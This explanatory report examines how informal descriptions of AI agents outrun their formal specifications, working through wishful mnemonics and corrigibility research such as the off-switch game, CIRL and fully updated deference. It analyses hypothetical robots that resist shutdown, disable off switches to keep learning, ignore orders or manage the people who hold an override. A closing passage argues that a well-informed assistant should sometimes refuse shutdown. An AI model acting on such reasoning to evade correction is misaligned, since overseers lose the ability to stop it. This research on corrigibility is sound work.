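# When Descriptions of AI Agents Promise More Than Their Formal Definitions Deliver

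## What a proposal says and what it specifies

AI alignment research aims to get artificial agents to do what people intend. Much of it consists of proposals in which a researcher describes an agent, defines mathematically how it chooses its actions, and argues that such an agent would be safe. Researchers usually describe the agent in ordinary language, for example as deferring to a human, noticing a mistake, or realising that its goals could be wrong. The mathematics contains states, actions, probabilities and a number to maximise. Sometimes all of the described behaviour follows from the mathematics, but sometimes only part of it does, and a reader who then takes the description for a summary of the result will misunderstand what has been shown.

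In this report, an informal claim is a sentence in ordinary language about what an agent will do or why. The formal specification consists of the definitions, objective, algorithm and assumptions from which the agent's behaviour can be derived. The gap is whatever part of the claim does not follow from the specification.

### Four layers of a proposal

A complete proposal has four layers. The first is the prose, which is the part most people read. The second is the formal definitions, which specify the possible states of the world, what the agent observes, which actions it can take and how the designer scores the outcomes. The third is a theorem about every agent that meets the definitions, or an algorithm that computes what such an agent does. The fourth is the system someone builds, which today is usually a neural network whose behaviour comes from training and is not derived from the definitions.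 Many papers in the field stop at the third layer, and some stop at the second.

A proof connects the second layer to the third. Even a machine-checked proof does not establish whether the formal definition of "defer" matches what the word ordinarily means, or whether the deployed network meets the theorem's assumptions.

A few terms recur in the second and third layers. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. A reward is a number that the designer attaches to states or actions, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on the stated objective, commonly the total reward an agent can expect. Expected utility is the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns them. If an action leads to a gain of 2 with probability 0.9 and a gain of 1 with probability 0.1, its expected utility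 is 1.9. Bayesian updating is the rule for changing those probabilities when evidence comes in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The probability of H after seeing the evidence equals H's earlier probability, multiplied by how likely the evidence would be if H were true and divided by how likely the evidence was overall.

Most documented cases of the gap between description and formal definition come from three areas of research: corrigibility, reward modelling and agent foundations. Corrigibility is, informally, an agent's readiness to be corrected or shut down without resisting or manipulating people, though formal definitions differ. Reward modelling means fitting a function to human judgements and then using it as the objective for training or planning. Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are and how they should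 reason and decide.

### A robot and a vase

Suppose the maker of a cleaning robot writes that the robot "notices a vase in its path and stops". The only line about vases in the specification subtracts a point if the run ends in a state labelled "vase broken".

Taken alone, that line makes many policies optimal. A robot that stops in front of the vase scores zero, the highest possible score, but so does a robot that never leaves its charger and detects nothing.

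To give the robot a reason to move, suppose the designer adds 2 points for cleaning the far end of a corridor and subtracts half a point if the robot gets there by a detour through the next room. There may be a vase in the corridor, which the robot would break by driving straight through, losing 1 point. If p is the probability that the robot's program assigns to the vase being there, the expected score is 2 − p for driving straight, 1.5 for going round and 0 for stopping. The optimal policy is to drive straight when p is below 0.5 and go round when p is above it. The robot never stops, because driving straight earns 1 point even if it is certain to break the vase. Saying that the robot "stops" is therefore false of the optimal policy, however well the robot sees. Making it true requires different numbers. For example, if the detour is closed and the penalty for breaking the vase is 5 points,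 stopping becomes the best choice once p passes 0.4.

Whether the robot "notices" depends on where p comes from, which the line about broken vases does not specify. Suppose p starts at 0.1 and the designer adds a camera that reports a vase 90 per cent of the time when one is there and 5 per cent of the time when none is. After a report, Bayes's rule raises p to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 0.67, and the robot goes round. Without a report, p falls to about 0.01 and the robot drives straight. This is a fair formal counterpart of noticing, because the vase changes the observation, which changes p and therefore the route. The noticing comes entirely from the camera model, which the designer had to add.

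With a camera that never records vases, every image is as likely with a vase in the corridor as without one. The likelihoods cancel in Bayes's rule, and p stays at 0.1 whether or not a vase is there. When there is one, the robot drives through it and loses its point, even though it has followed the optimal policy given what it can observe.

| Camera | Starting p | Report | Updated p | Straight | Round | Stop | Best choice |
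|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.1 | Vase | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0 | Go round |
| Working | 0.1 | None | 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.5 | 0 | Drive straight |
| Blind to vases | 0.1 | None possible | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0 | Drive straight |
| Blind to vases | 0.6 | None possible | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0 | Go round |

The last row is the most misleading. A blind robot whose designer set the starting probability at 0.6 takes the detour every time, whether or not there is a vase. Anyone who watched it only in corridors with vases would report that it notices them.

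The problem is worse if the program computes the label "vase broken" from the blind camera's own images. Then no state ever receives the label, the penalty never applies, and the robot drives straight even if its program puts p at 1. In every version, the original line implies that, between two routes alike in all other respects, the optimal policy takes the one less likely, by the program's own probabilities, to end in a state with that label. This is useful, but much weaker than a guarantee that the robot will notice and stop.

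The gap differs from specification gaming, in which a system exploits a badly chosen objective. Suppose the program applies the label "vase broken" only while there are shards on the floor, and the robot learns to smash the vase and vacuum up the pieces. The robot earns a high score under the specification, but the specification doesn't match what the designer wanted. The blind robot exploits nothing, since it breaks the vase and is penalized. Its specification doesn't match the sentence in the brochure, and a careful reader could have noticed this on paper before anyone built the robot. The two faults can occur together or separately. For example, a maker could accurately write that the robot "avoids leaving visible shards" and still end up with a robot that hides them.

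### Names that do the work of mechanisms

Complaints about descriptions that promise more than a program delivers are half a century old. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, ridiculed several habits of his fellow AI researchers and, according to Paine (2009), admitted to having them himself. He called one of these habits the wishful mnemonic, which is naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. His best-known example is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that, until proven innocent, this researcher is "merely begging the question" and is the person most likely to be misled. He suggested renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements some part of understanding. The loop could also be named for what it does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER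 if the theory is that understanding consists in finding where networks of nodes intersect.

McDermott thought naming things by their purpose was liberating in ordinary programming, where the programmer already knows how to do the task and can leave the details for later. He objected to the practice for understanding, because nobody yet knew how to program it. He also criticised Conniver, an AI programming language he had helped design, in which multiple databases were called CONTEXTS. He complained that the name made understanding a sentence in context look easy.

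McDermott also criticized a habit that bears on the fourth layer. As Paine describes it, a researcher finds the faults in version I of a program and then acts as though he had written version II. Nobody builds the better version, and the belief that it more or less exists discourages others from trying. McDermott conceded at the end that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the pitfalls and did good work in spite of them. According to the blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used his phrase "wishful mnemonics" in her paper "Why AI is Harder Than We Think" to name the third of the fallacies about AI that she lists.

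The renaming test works on data as well as on loops. In *Truly Part of You*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of AI, retells McDermott's example of a program that stores the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link between two labels, HAPPINESS and STATE-OF-MIND. Once the second label is renamed G1073, the program's apparent knowledge shrinks. Yudkowsky replaced every name, which leaves G1071(G1072, G1073), and nothing in that expression shows that it is about happiness. If you delete the English names, he wrote, "they don't grow back". The same test applies to the label "vase broken". If it is renamed G0034 in the robot with the working camera, a stranger reading the code could still work out that G0034 has to do with something fragile in the corridor. In the robot that computes the label from a blind camera, G0034 is a number that never changes, and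 the stranger could not work out that it was meant to describe a vase.

Yudkowsky (2008) later turned from names in programs to whole designs for minds in *Dreams of AI Design*, which held that building AI means "reducing the mental to the non-mental". His comic example starts from Aristotle, who thought that the brain cools the blood and that humans are calmer than other animals because their brains are larger. On that theory, cooling a computer should make it contemplative. But the theory doesn't explain "contemplative" in non-mental terms, so the only way to predict what the machine would do is to imagine being contemplative oneself, which relies on a human brain to supply what the design should have specified. Saying that contemplation "emerges" from many neurons doesn't explain it either.

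Yudkowsky contrasted this with reductions he thought genuine. A search tree, which works through the possible moves and the opponent's best replies, makes it possible to write a chess program, whereas describing good moves as prudent and likely to win does not. Judea Pearl's work on conditional independence did something similar for reasoning about causes. It explains, step by step, why a person who hears that the burglar alarm has gone off, and then learns of a small earthquake, stops believing there was a burglar. Bayes's theorem does the same for reasoning from evidence, though Yudkowsky added that this was only the first step, since one must still say what the hypotheses are and where they come from. The vase robot's program, for example, included Bayes's rule from the start, but the rule did nothing until someone specified a camera that responds to vases.

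In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher Alex Turner applied McDermott's complaint to Yudkowsky's readers. He quoted McDermott at length and then listed terms from machine learning and AI safety whose everyday meanings, he thought, distort people's reasoning: "reward", "agent", "optimal", "utility", "objectives", "power-seeking", "attention mechanism", and even "training" and "learning". Unlike McDermott's UNDERSTAND, most of these terms have exact technical definitions. Turner argued that people reason from the everyday meaning and attribute their conclusions to the technical definition.

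The reward in the vase example, for instance, was a score that the robot's program used to compare routes. In reinforcement learning, where a network is trained by trying actions and receiving numbers in return, the reward is a signal that the training procedure uses to adjust the network. That definition doesn't imply that the finished network contains the number, predicts it or seeks it. In Turner's words, "reward optimizes the AI, but AI probably won't optimize the reward". A researcher who proves something about policies that maximise reward, and then calls a trained network "a reward maximiser", has moved from the third layer to the fourth relying only on the shared word. Turner recommended substituting a longer description, at least in private thought. For "optimal", he suggested a phrase about the artifact having settled under repeated updates to its policy.

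Turner also made a larger claim, that a good part of the case for expecting accidents with advanced AI "comes down to a set of subtle word games". Readers disputed this. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches how to control untrusted AI systems, agreed that the terms are suggestive and that people who never break them down will run into trouble. But he thought the terms were fairly harmless for anyone who has used them in technical work long enough to lose the everyday associations. He also pointed out that misleading vocabulary is weak evidence that the arguments using it fail. Turner replied that the larger claim was a separate belief, which he had not meant the essay to support.

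Their thread contains one worked test of the issue, on an argument by the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra about how a trained system might come to seize control. One side held that her argument relied on the word "reward" to make certain long-term goals look likely. Greenblatt replied that the argument would still stand if the word were replaced throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". McDermott applied the same test to a program, and it is a better way to settle such disputes than judging the vocabulary alone. Another reader made the general case for this approach. By "expectation" he meant a weighted average over a probability distribution, not an inner anticipation, and he did not want to have to prove this every time he spoke. He thought it better to check arguments, and to unpack a term when it has led to an error.

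Turner replied that he mostly did this already. He had heard the words, talked to the speakers, and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words. He estimated that such confusions had lost him about 3,000 hours, and he worried most about newcomers. Both sides were reporting impressions from conversation, and even a count of the words in published papers would not show whom they had misled. The defence from experience concerns only what the writer means, but an alignment proposal also has readers who have never trained a network. The detachment takes effort even for experts. One participant who keeps both meanings in mind while listening said that this strains his working memory so much that he can hardly do it when tired.

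### The case for beliefs and goals

It can be reasonable to describe a machine in mental terms. The best-known defence of the practice is by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means working out the thing's behaviour from its material constitution and the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that it will do what it was designed to do, as people do when they predict that an alarm clock will ring at the hour they set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Taking the intentional stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires.

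Dennett's examples include people, clams and thermostats. Someone playing a chess computer might reason that it will not take their knight because it knows this would lose its rook, and it does not want that. This predicts the move without any need to read the code. Dennett concluded that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer in the fullest sense. His *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) adds that this holds of a system "whatever its innards".

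The strategy predicts the behavior of the robot with the working camera well. If we credit the robot with a belief that there is a vase ahead, a strong desire for a clean corridor and a weaker one for an unbroken vase, we can predict the detour without any arithmetic. This shortcut is even more useful for a large neural network, where the arithmetic is available but hardly anyone can follow it. For the blind robot, the same description wrongly predicts a detour or, when the starting probability is 0.6, a difference in behavior between corridors with vases and corridors without them. So Dennett's standard rules out "notices" in the same cases as a derivation from the specification does, provided that somebody tests the robot both with and without a vase.

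People seldom do, and Dennett's account of how they attribute beliefs helps explain why. Dennett observed that we usually assume anyone exposed to a thing for long enough comes to know about it, and that we are slow to accept excuses for not knowing. With people, this assumption is nearly always right. A bystander who sees a robot's lens pointing at a vase assumes the same of the robot, but the assumption fails there because the specification doesn't say whether the lens exposes the program to vases.

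The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that Dennett had asked for too much. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy (1979) wrote that concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories. They break down if they must be exact in every conceivable state of the world, but that is no reason to give them up where they work. A householder's knowledge of a thermostat is often easiest to express in terms of what the thermostat believes, even though the repairman thinks about its design and physics. McCarthy also doubted that crediting a system with beliefs always means crediting it with goals, and guessed that much more partial descriptions would be reasonable. On his view, "the robot registers vases" could be a sound description of a machine even if "it cares about vases" would be nonsense. But an approximate theory has limits, and McCarthy warned that beyond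 them the ordinary understanding of a word no longer settles how to apply it.

Alignment proposals mostly concern what lies beyond those limits. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, the pseudonymous writer jbkjr (2021) based the meaning of "agent" in discussions of AI risk on Dennett's account. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, largely agreed but thought something was missing. If a system counts as an agent because the intentional strategy has predicted its behaviour so far, that success does not explain why the strategy should keep working in circumstances that have never occurred, which are the ones that arguments about catastrophe concern. Shah wrote that this requires something else, such as details of the mechanism, trends in the data, or an analysis of which solutions training tends to favour. jbkjr accepted that these were additional assumptions and kept Dennett's account as the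 definition, with the assumptions added to it.

Shah's point about predictions of disaster applies equally to predictions of safety. A record of deferring to people in the laboratory does not by itself explain why a system would defer in a situation that is new to both the system and the people. An agent that nobody has built has no record at all, so only its specification can yet justify describing it, as Dennett allows, in terms of beliefs and goals.

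## Robots said to defer because they are uncertain

One long-running proposal for corrigibility does have a specification from which deference follows. It informally claims that a robot that is unsure what people want will let them switch it off, because their decision gives it information it lacks. For the formal result to hold, the robot must be uncertain and the person's decisions must be reliable enough to be worth waiting for.

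The proposal is based on assistance games, models in which a person and a robot share one objective that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three principles behind these games. The robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), Fern and colleagues introduced assistance games in 2014, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reintroduced them in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

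*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) formally defines the game by the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probabilities with which those actions lead to new states, the goals the person might have, a reward that depends on the goal, a starting probability for each combination of state and goal, and a discount on later rewards. At each step the person acts, and the robot updates its probabilities for her goal by Bayes's rule and then acts. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total reward. The definition does not include obedience, so a robot that solves the game defers only where deferring has the highest expected reward.

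### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces shutdown to a single decision. The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can take the action without asking, which covers disabling the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Both players receive whatever the outcome is worth to the person.

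Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, and p is above one half. Acting without asking has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Since this is above 0, the robot never does best by switching itself off. Now suppose the person judges the action wrongly with probability e, whether it is good or bad, and that asking her costs c. Waiting is then worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e − c = p − e − c.

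Waiting beats acting when p − e − c is greater than 2p − 1, which simplifies to

e + c < 1 − p.

The right-hand side is the probability that the robot does harm by acting alone. The robot therefore waits when its chance of being wrong is greater than the person's chance of being wrong plus the penalty for asking her. Here, "prefers" to wait means only that waiting has the higher expected value.

At p = 0.6, the robot waits as long as e + c is below 0.4. At p = 0.95, the limit falls to 0.05, so the robot no longer consults a person who errs one time in ten.

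| p | Acting | Waiting, e + c = 0 | Waiting, e + c = 0.03 | Waiting, e + c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

If the person makes no errors and asking her doesn't lower the payoff, waiting beats acting immediately by 1 − p, so even a confident robot does better by waiting unless p = 1, when the two options tie. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse, whatever the distribution of values, because a rational person stops the action exactly when it is worth less than 0. In this one-round game, a robot therefore gains by bypassing the person only if she errs or asking her lowers the payoff. It may also wrongly calculate that bypassing her would help, but only if its model of her or of the action is wrong.

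The result needs the person's choice to depend on what the action is worth. If e is one half, her answer is a coin toss, and a robot with p = 0.6 gets 0.1 from waiting and 0.2 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a random press of the off switch to a lightning strike, which carries no information about whether the robot was making a mistake. Their example of a person the robot should not consult is a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. They also considered people who make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise, and found that the robot's incentive to wait grows with its uncertainty and shrinks with the person's unreliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) analysed this trade-off without the original paper's assumption that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling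 game* (2025) reached matching results: the robot never disables the switch when the person is fully rational, but when the person is fallible, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A designer cannot make the robot safe by making it as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want cannot pick anything useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

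### Fully updated deference

In the formula, p can change while e + c stays the same. Each observation that supports an action raises p and lowers 1 − p, so a robot that keeps gathering such evidence will eventually stop asking about that action. If e + c is 0.03, it stops when p passes 0.97. Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once the robot has learned all it can from people, it loses its reason to defer to them.

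If the robot has learned correctly, little is lost, since at p = 0.99 it will be wrong one time in a hundred. But an off switch is meant for cases where the robot's model of people is mistaken, and p may then be close to 1 for an action that the person would certainly stop.

The robot may also have reason to evade the switch before it has finished learning. Suppose it does so, keeps observing people until it can judge the action with an error rate of f, and then decides for itself. If the extra observation lowers its payoff by k, the same arithmetic gives this plan a value of p − f − k, which is better than waiting whenever f + k is below e + c. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the press of the switch is the only source of information about the objective. They acknowledged in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then choose.

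*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer tries to switch it off. The AI concludes that blue is unlikely to be right and that letting people take over is better than guessing between the other two. But it calculates that it would do better still by resisting, finding out which of the two is right, and then making that, even though people may want none of the three.

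The essay also includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell answered that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero at the start. If they had left out the exact truth but included something 0.1 per cent different, he added, the AI would probably still serve people far better than their own unaided efforts. Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when it expects no further evidence worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. By then, the average of the goals it still considers possible might be far from anything people want. According to the essay, the main disagreement is over whether the AI can end up with a model of human values that is wrong and that nobody can correct. The formula cannot settle this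 because it takes p as given, and the dispute is about how the robot arrives at p.

One of Russell's remarks in the exchange is an example of the gap. He summarised the off-switch result as showing that, whatever the action, the AI will announce it and wait "unless it is already certain what the human will decide". This is correct if the person never makes mistakes, as the theorem assumes. But if p = 0.95, e = 0.1 and feedback is free, the person will switch the robot off with probability 0.14. The robot is therefore not certain what she will decide, yet acting is worth 0.9 and waiting only 0.85. Russell's summary left out the person's effectiveness, which the paper had listed as a condition alongside the robot's uncertainty.

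In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) starts from the opposite premise, with an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in a human override, either as evidence about the goal or as a correction of its own mistakes in pursuing it. If the agent expects an override to set back its goal, it gains something by making the override less likely, whatever the goal is. In the formula, this amounts to p = 1 with a fallible person, where acting is worth 1 and waiting is worth 1 − e − c.

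Clark then argues that a benevolent goal might not remove the problem. An agent whose goal is human welfare has no reason to destroy people, but it may still have reason to manage the few who hold the override, because harm to them counts for little in the total welfare of a whole population. Clark states that for agents uncertain of their objective, deferring is the better choice under the conditions of the off-switch literature. The two results are compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the agent's model treats an override as information.

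A robot could know exactly what a person wants and still have p below 1, because it might be wrong about what its action will do. Clark's definition of "settled" brings out this possibility, which talk of uncertain goals tends to hide. In a footnote, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that, lacking some key fact, chooses a course that the person knows to be disastrous. Clark concedes that people disagree about how many systems hold their goals as settled, and that nobody has tested the half of the definition that concerns competence.

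### More rounds, human mistakes and the cost of asking

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes three further conditions of the one-round result in turn. It first lets the game run for 100 rounds, with a perfectly rational person and no penalty for giving feedback. The robot proposes an action, the person tells it to shut off, and it correctly infers that the action is harmful. In a one-round game it would shut off, since it could gain nothing by staying on. With 99 rounds left, it might still find a second action that she would approve, so it disobeys the instruction, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes that action in the next.

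The problem is that the game allows only two answers, "go ahead" and "shut off", so a person cannot reject one proposal without shutting the robot off. Freedman and Gleave's fix adds a third answer, "wait". If the person says "shut off" when they could have said "wait", the robot can conclude that no remaining action is worth staying on for.

Next they let the person make mistakes, such as wrongly ordering a shutdown 10 per cent of the time. They argued that people will err more often as plans grow longer and more complicated, which makes the robot more likely to ignore them. To fix this, they proposed having people judge only small, simple steps. A reader objected that small steps aren't always easier to judge, since someone approving each bit that an AI sends over the internet wouldn't know what the bits meant together.

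Acting in small steps also means asking more questions, and the third condition was that asking has no downside. Freedman and Gleave imagined a household robot that asks whether it should shut off before picking up a mug, before rinsing a plate and before touching a cushion. People would find it useless. A robot that tries not to waste their time will skip the question whenever it is fairly sure of the answer, so it will sometimes act without giving anyone the chance to stop it. Freedman and Gleave offered no fix that restores full deference in this case. They proposed treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, because the robots in their examples mostly paused or became more cautious and were unlikely to carry out the action a person had rejected. This is encouraging, but they built the examples to show how deference fails, and it is unclear whether failures in other games would be as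 mild.

The same reader thought human error was the wrong thing to worry about, because the serious failures come when the robot's model of the person is wrong. If that model captures exactly how and how often she errs, the robot can allow for her errors and mostly do what is good for her.

### Robots with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) had already described a case of this kind. A robot chooses between a cautious action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which value is correct. There is a one in ten chance that a programmer has made a sign error that causes the robot to compute the −50 as +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person tells it, because both of the values it considers possible are greater than 1. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5 per cent of the time,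 which contributes −2.5 points to the average score. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average score is negative however well the person plays.

Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that carrying on is worth more than stopping, so it ignores the instruction. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the cautious action and shut the robot down when it disobeys, which raises the game's value to 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the states in which the switch works, it will, and the expected loss returns. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly.

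In the formula, the sign error sets p to 1, because the robot considers no possibility in which the risky action is the worse one. As the robot sees it, the person's orders then have nothing to correct. The earlier theorems assume that the robot's probabilities are right given what it has observed, and Carey pointed out that a designer who could guarantee this would need an off switch much less. He argued for a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong. He also wanted the robot to have no incentive to remove the module.

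In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modeled orders in general. Their robot treats a person's order as evidence about her preferences, then decides whether to follow it. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the person is perfectly rational. If she isn't, the robot sometimes disobeys, and on average she is better off as a result. They give the example of a self-driving car that should hand over control to an owner worried about its speed in snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident.

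That theorem also assumes that the robot has a correct model of what the person cares about. In simulations with ten actions described by ten features, Milli and colleagues removed some of the features from the robot's model. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes served the person worse than a robot that followed every order. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, which is the safer error.

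They also proposed a way for the robot to detect the problem. It obeys every order for a trial period, ten rounds in their simulation. For each order, it infers a goal from that order alone and checks whether pursuing that goal would have led it to obey. With a complete model, this should happen nearly every time. If it doesn't, the robot's model probably lacks something the person cares about, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulation, this check improved the robot's performance when its model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't. Carey replied with an example of a robot whose program cannot tell two actions apart. It predicts the person's orders perfectly and passes the trial, but then always performs the wrong one of the two, so if the right one is shutting down, it never shuts down. Six years later, Carey and Everitt (2023) wrote in *Human Control* that nobody had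 yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept corrective instructions across plausible toy examples.

A robot without any bug can still be impossible to correct if it starts out too confident in the wrong goal. In an example by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the person has one of two shapes in mind. At one point, placing a block at the side is the only good move for the shape she wants, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. If it gives the right shape probability b, seeing her place a block at the side raises that probability to 2b / (1 + b). When b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing her block on top also leads to the wrong shape, so she cannot prevent it.

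Their solution is a robot that reads her moves as deliberate signals. A person who knows the robot is watching will choose the move that best shows what she wants, and a robot that expects this can learn more from the same move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that in one class of assistance games, where every goal can be matched to a distinguishing action, a single round of this reasoning identifies the goal whatever the robot believed beforehand. For games of that class, the formal result supports the informal description. Critics had worried about people who do not choose their moves as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that their robot responds more to human actions even when its model of the person is inaccurate.

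*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated games in which the person's preferences may change from round to round. It measures success by the reward the two players earn together, and proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn in an adaptive setting.

All of these models assume there is a goal to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that the robot is uncertain about which utility function a person has but always assumes that she has one. If some human values cannot be compared on a single scale, the function the robot is estimating does not exist, and making the robot more uncertain about which function is right will not reveal that.

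### What the person cannot see

The person in the original game knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption and kept the rest, including a rational person and free feedback. In their main example a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant has obtained deletion code that works on only one of them. She knows the version, the assistant knows the type of code, and all four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values, and not running it is worth 0:

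| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best reply is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, because she can't see which code it has. This gives an average payoff of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is the only optimal pair of policies. Under it, the assistant bypasses a rational person even though asking her carries no penalty, and one time in four it runs code she would have stopped had she known what it was.

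Garber and colleagues also proved that there is an optimal solution in which the assistant always asks if the person knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her everything it has observed. Partial improvements in what she knows or what it can tell her can make it ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person can see only the first digit of the version number, but it stops asking about one type of code when she can see the whole number. Letting the assistant send one more message can also change it from always asking to hardly ever asking.

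Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown matters even when the assistant's policy is by definition the best one for the person, because the payoffs in a model may leave out part of what she wants. An assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise those payoffs may then be harming her. Their results concern optimal pairs of policies, and they note that algorithms that fail to find these pairs may behave differently. Other work has since built on the game, including Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which extends it.

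### Listening without obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described their argument as exactly analogous to a theorem about the value of information, under which free information never makes a decision worse on average. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) showed that the analogy fails once people's signals can mislead. His example, adapted from one of Russell's, concerns an assistant called Rob who may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average. If he asks, Alice agrees 90 per cent of the time, and the booking is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5.

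Suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is deceiving herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which drops below 40 when ε passes about 1.2 per cent. This threshold depends on how sure Rob was to begin with. In Russell's version, the value lies between −40 and 60, and by the same calculation Rob keeps asking unless Alice errs more than about 31 per cent of the time. Neth points out that for any error rate above zero, there is some level of confidence at which Rob stops asking.

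The theorem about information still holds for Rob, who would never lose by hearing Alice's answer and then making up his own mind. But deferring commits him to doing what she says. At an error rate of 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel even after hearing her say no, because he would judge it likely enough that the "no" was a mistake. Similarly, in the ±1 example, when asking is free, a robot that hears "stop" still expects the action to do good if e is greater than 1 − p, which is exactly when it would have preferred not to ask. A robot that listens to people and a robot that defers to them therefore behave the same only while people are reliable enough.

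The off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly, since the robot would defer whatever it initially believed. This is nearly true if the person is infallible, because the robot then waits at any p below 1. But Neth points out that with a fallible person, whether the robot waits depends on its starting probabilities, and presumes that these are as hard to specify as the preferences themselves.

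The theorem about information assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes's rule. Some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes can favour avoiding evidence, because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and Neth shows that an agent that gives any probability to failing at it can sometimes do best by refusing free information. He responds to the objection that such cases might be rare by arguing that a single failure to defer could be irreversible, and that misleading signals about what people want are common. A proof that relies on strong assumptions may cover few real agents, but weakening those assumptions may leave it unable to establish much.

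### Whether a good assistant would always allow shutdown

Rohin Shah, who led a 2020 paper in favour of assistance games, accepts much of this criticism but thinks it misses what the games are good for. He calls them "math poetry about what we want". They describe mathematically what it would mean for a machine to help someone, but they don't explain how to build such a machine.

He does not see it as an objection that an assistant might refuse to shut down. If a toddler in a rage wished its parents dead, they would not kill themselves, even if they cared about nothing but the toddler. An assistant with an accurate model of people should likewise sometimes refuse an order, for the same reason that Milli and colleagues' robot disobeys. He is also not troubled that an assistant that has learned everything ends up maximising a fixed objective. People fear fixed objectives because they expect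 to get them wrong, but an assistant with billions of years ahead of it could reasonably spend a thousand of them learning a single fact about what people want, if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that this would double the value of the outcome.

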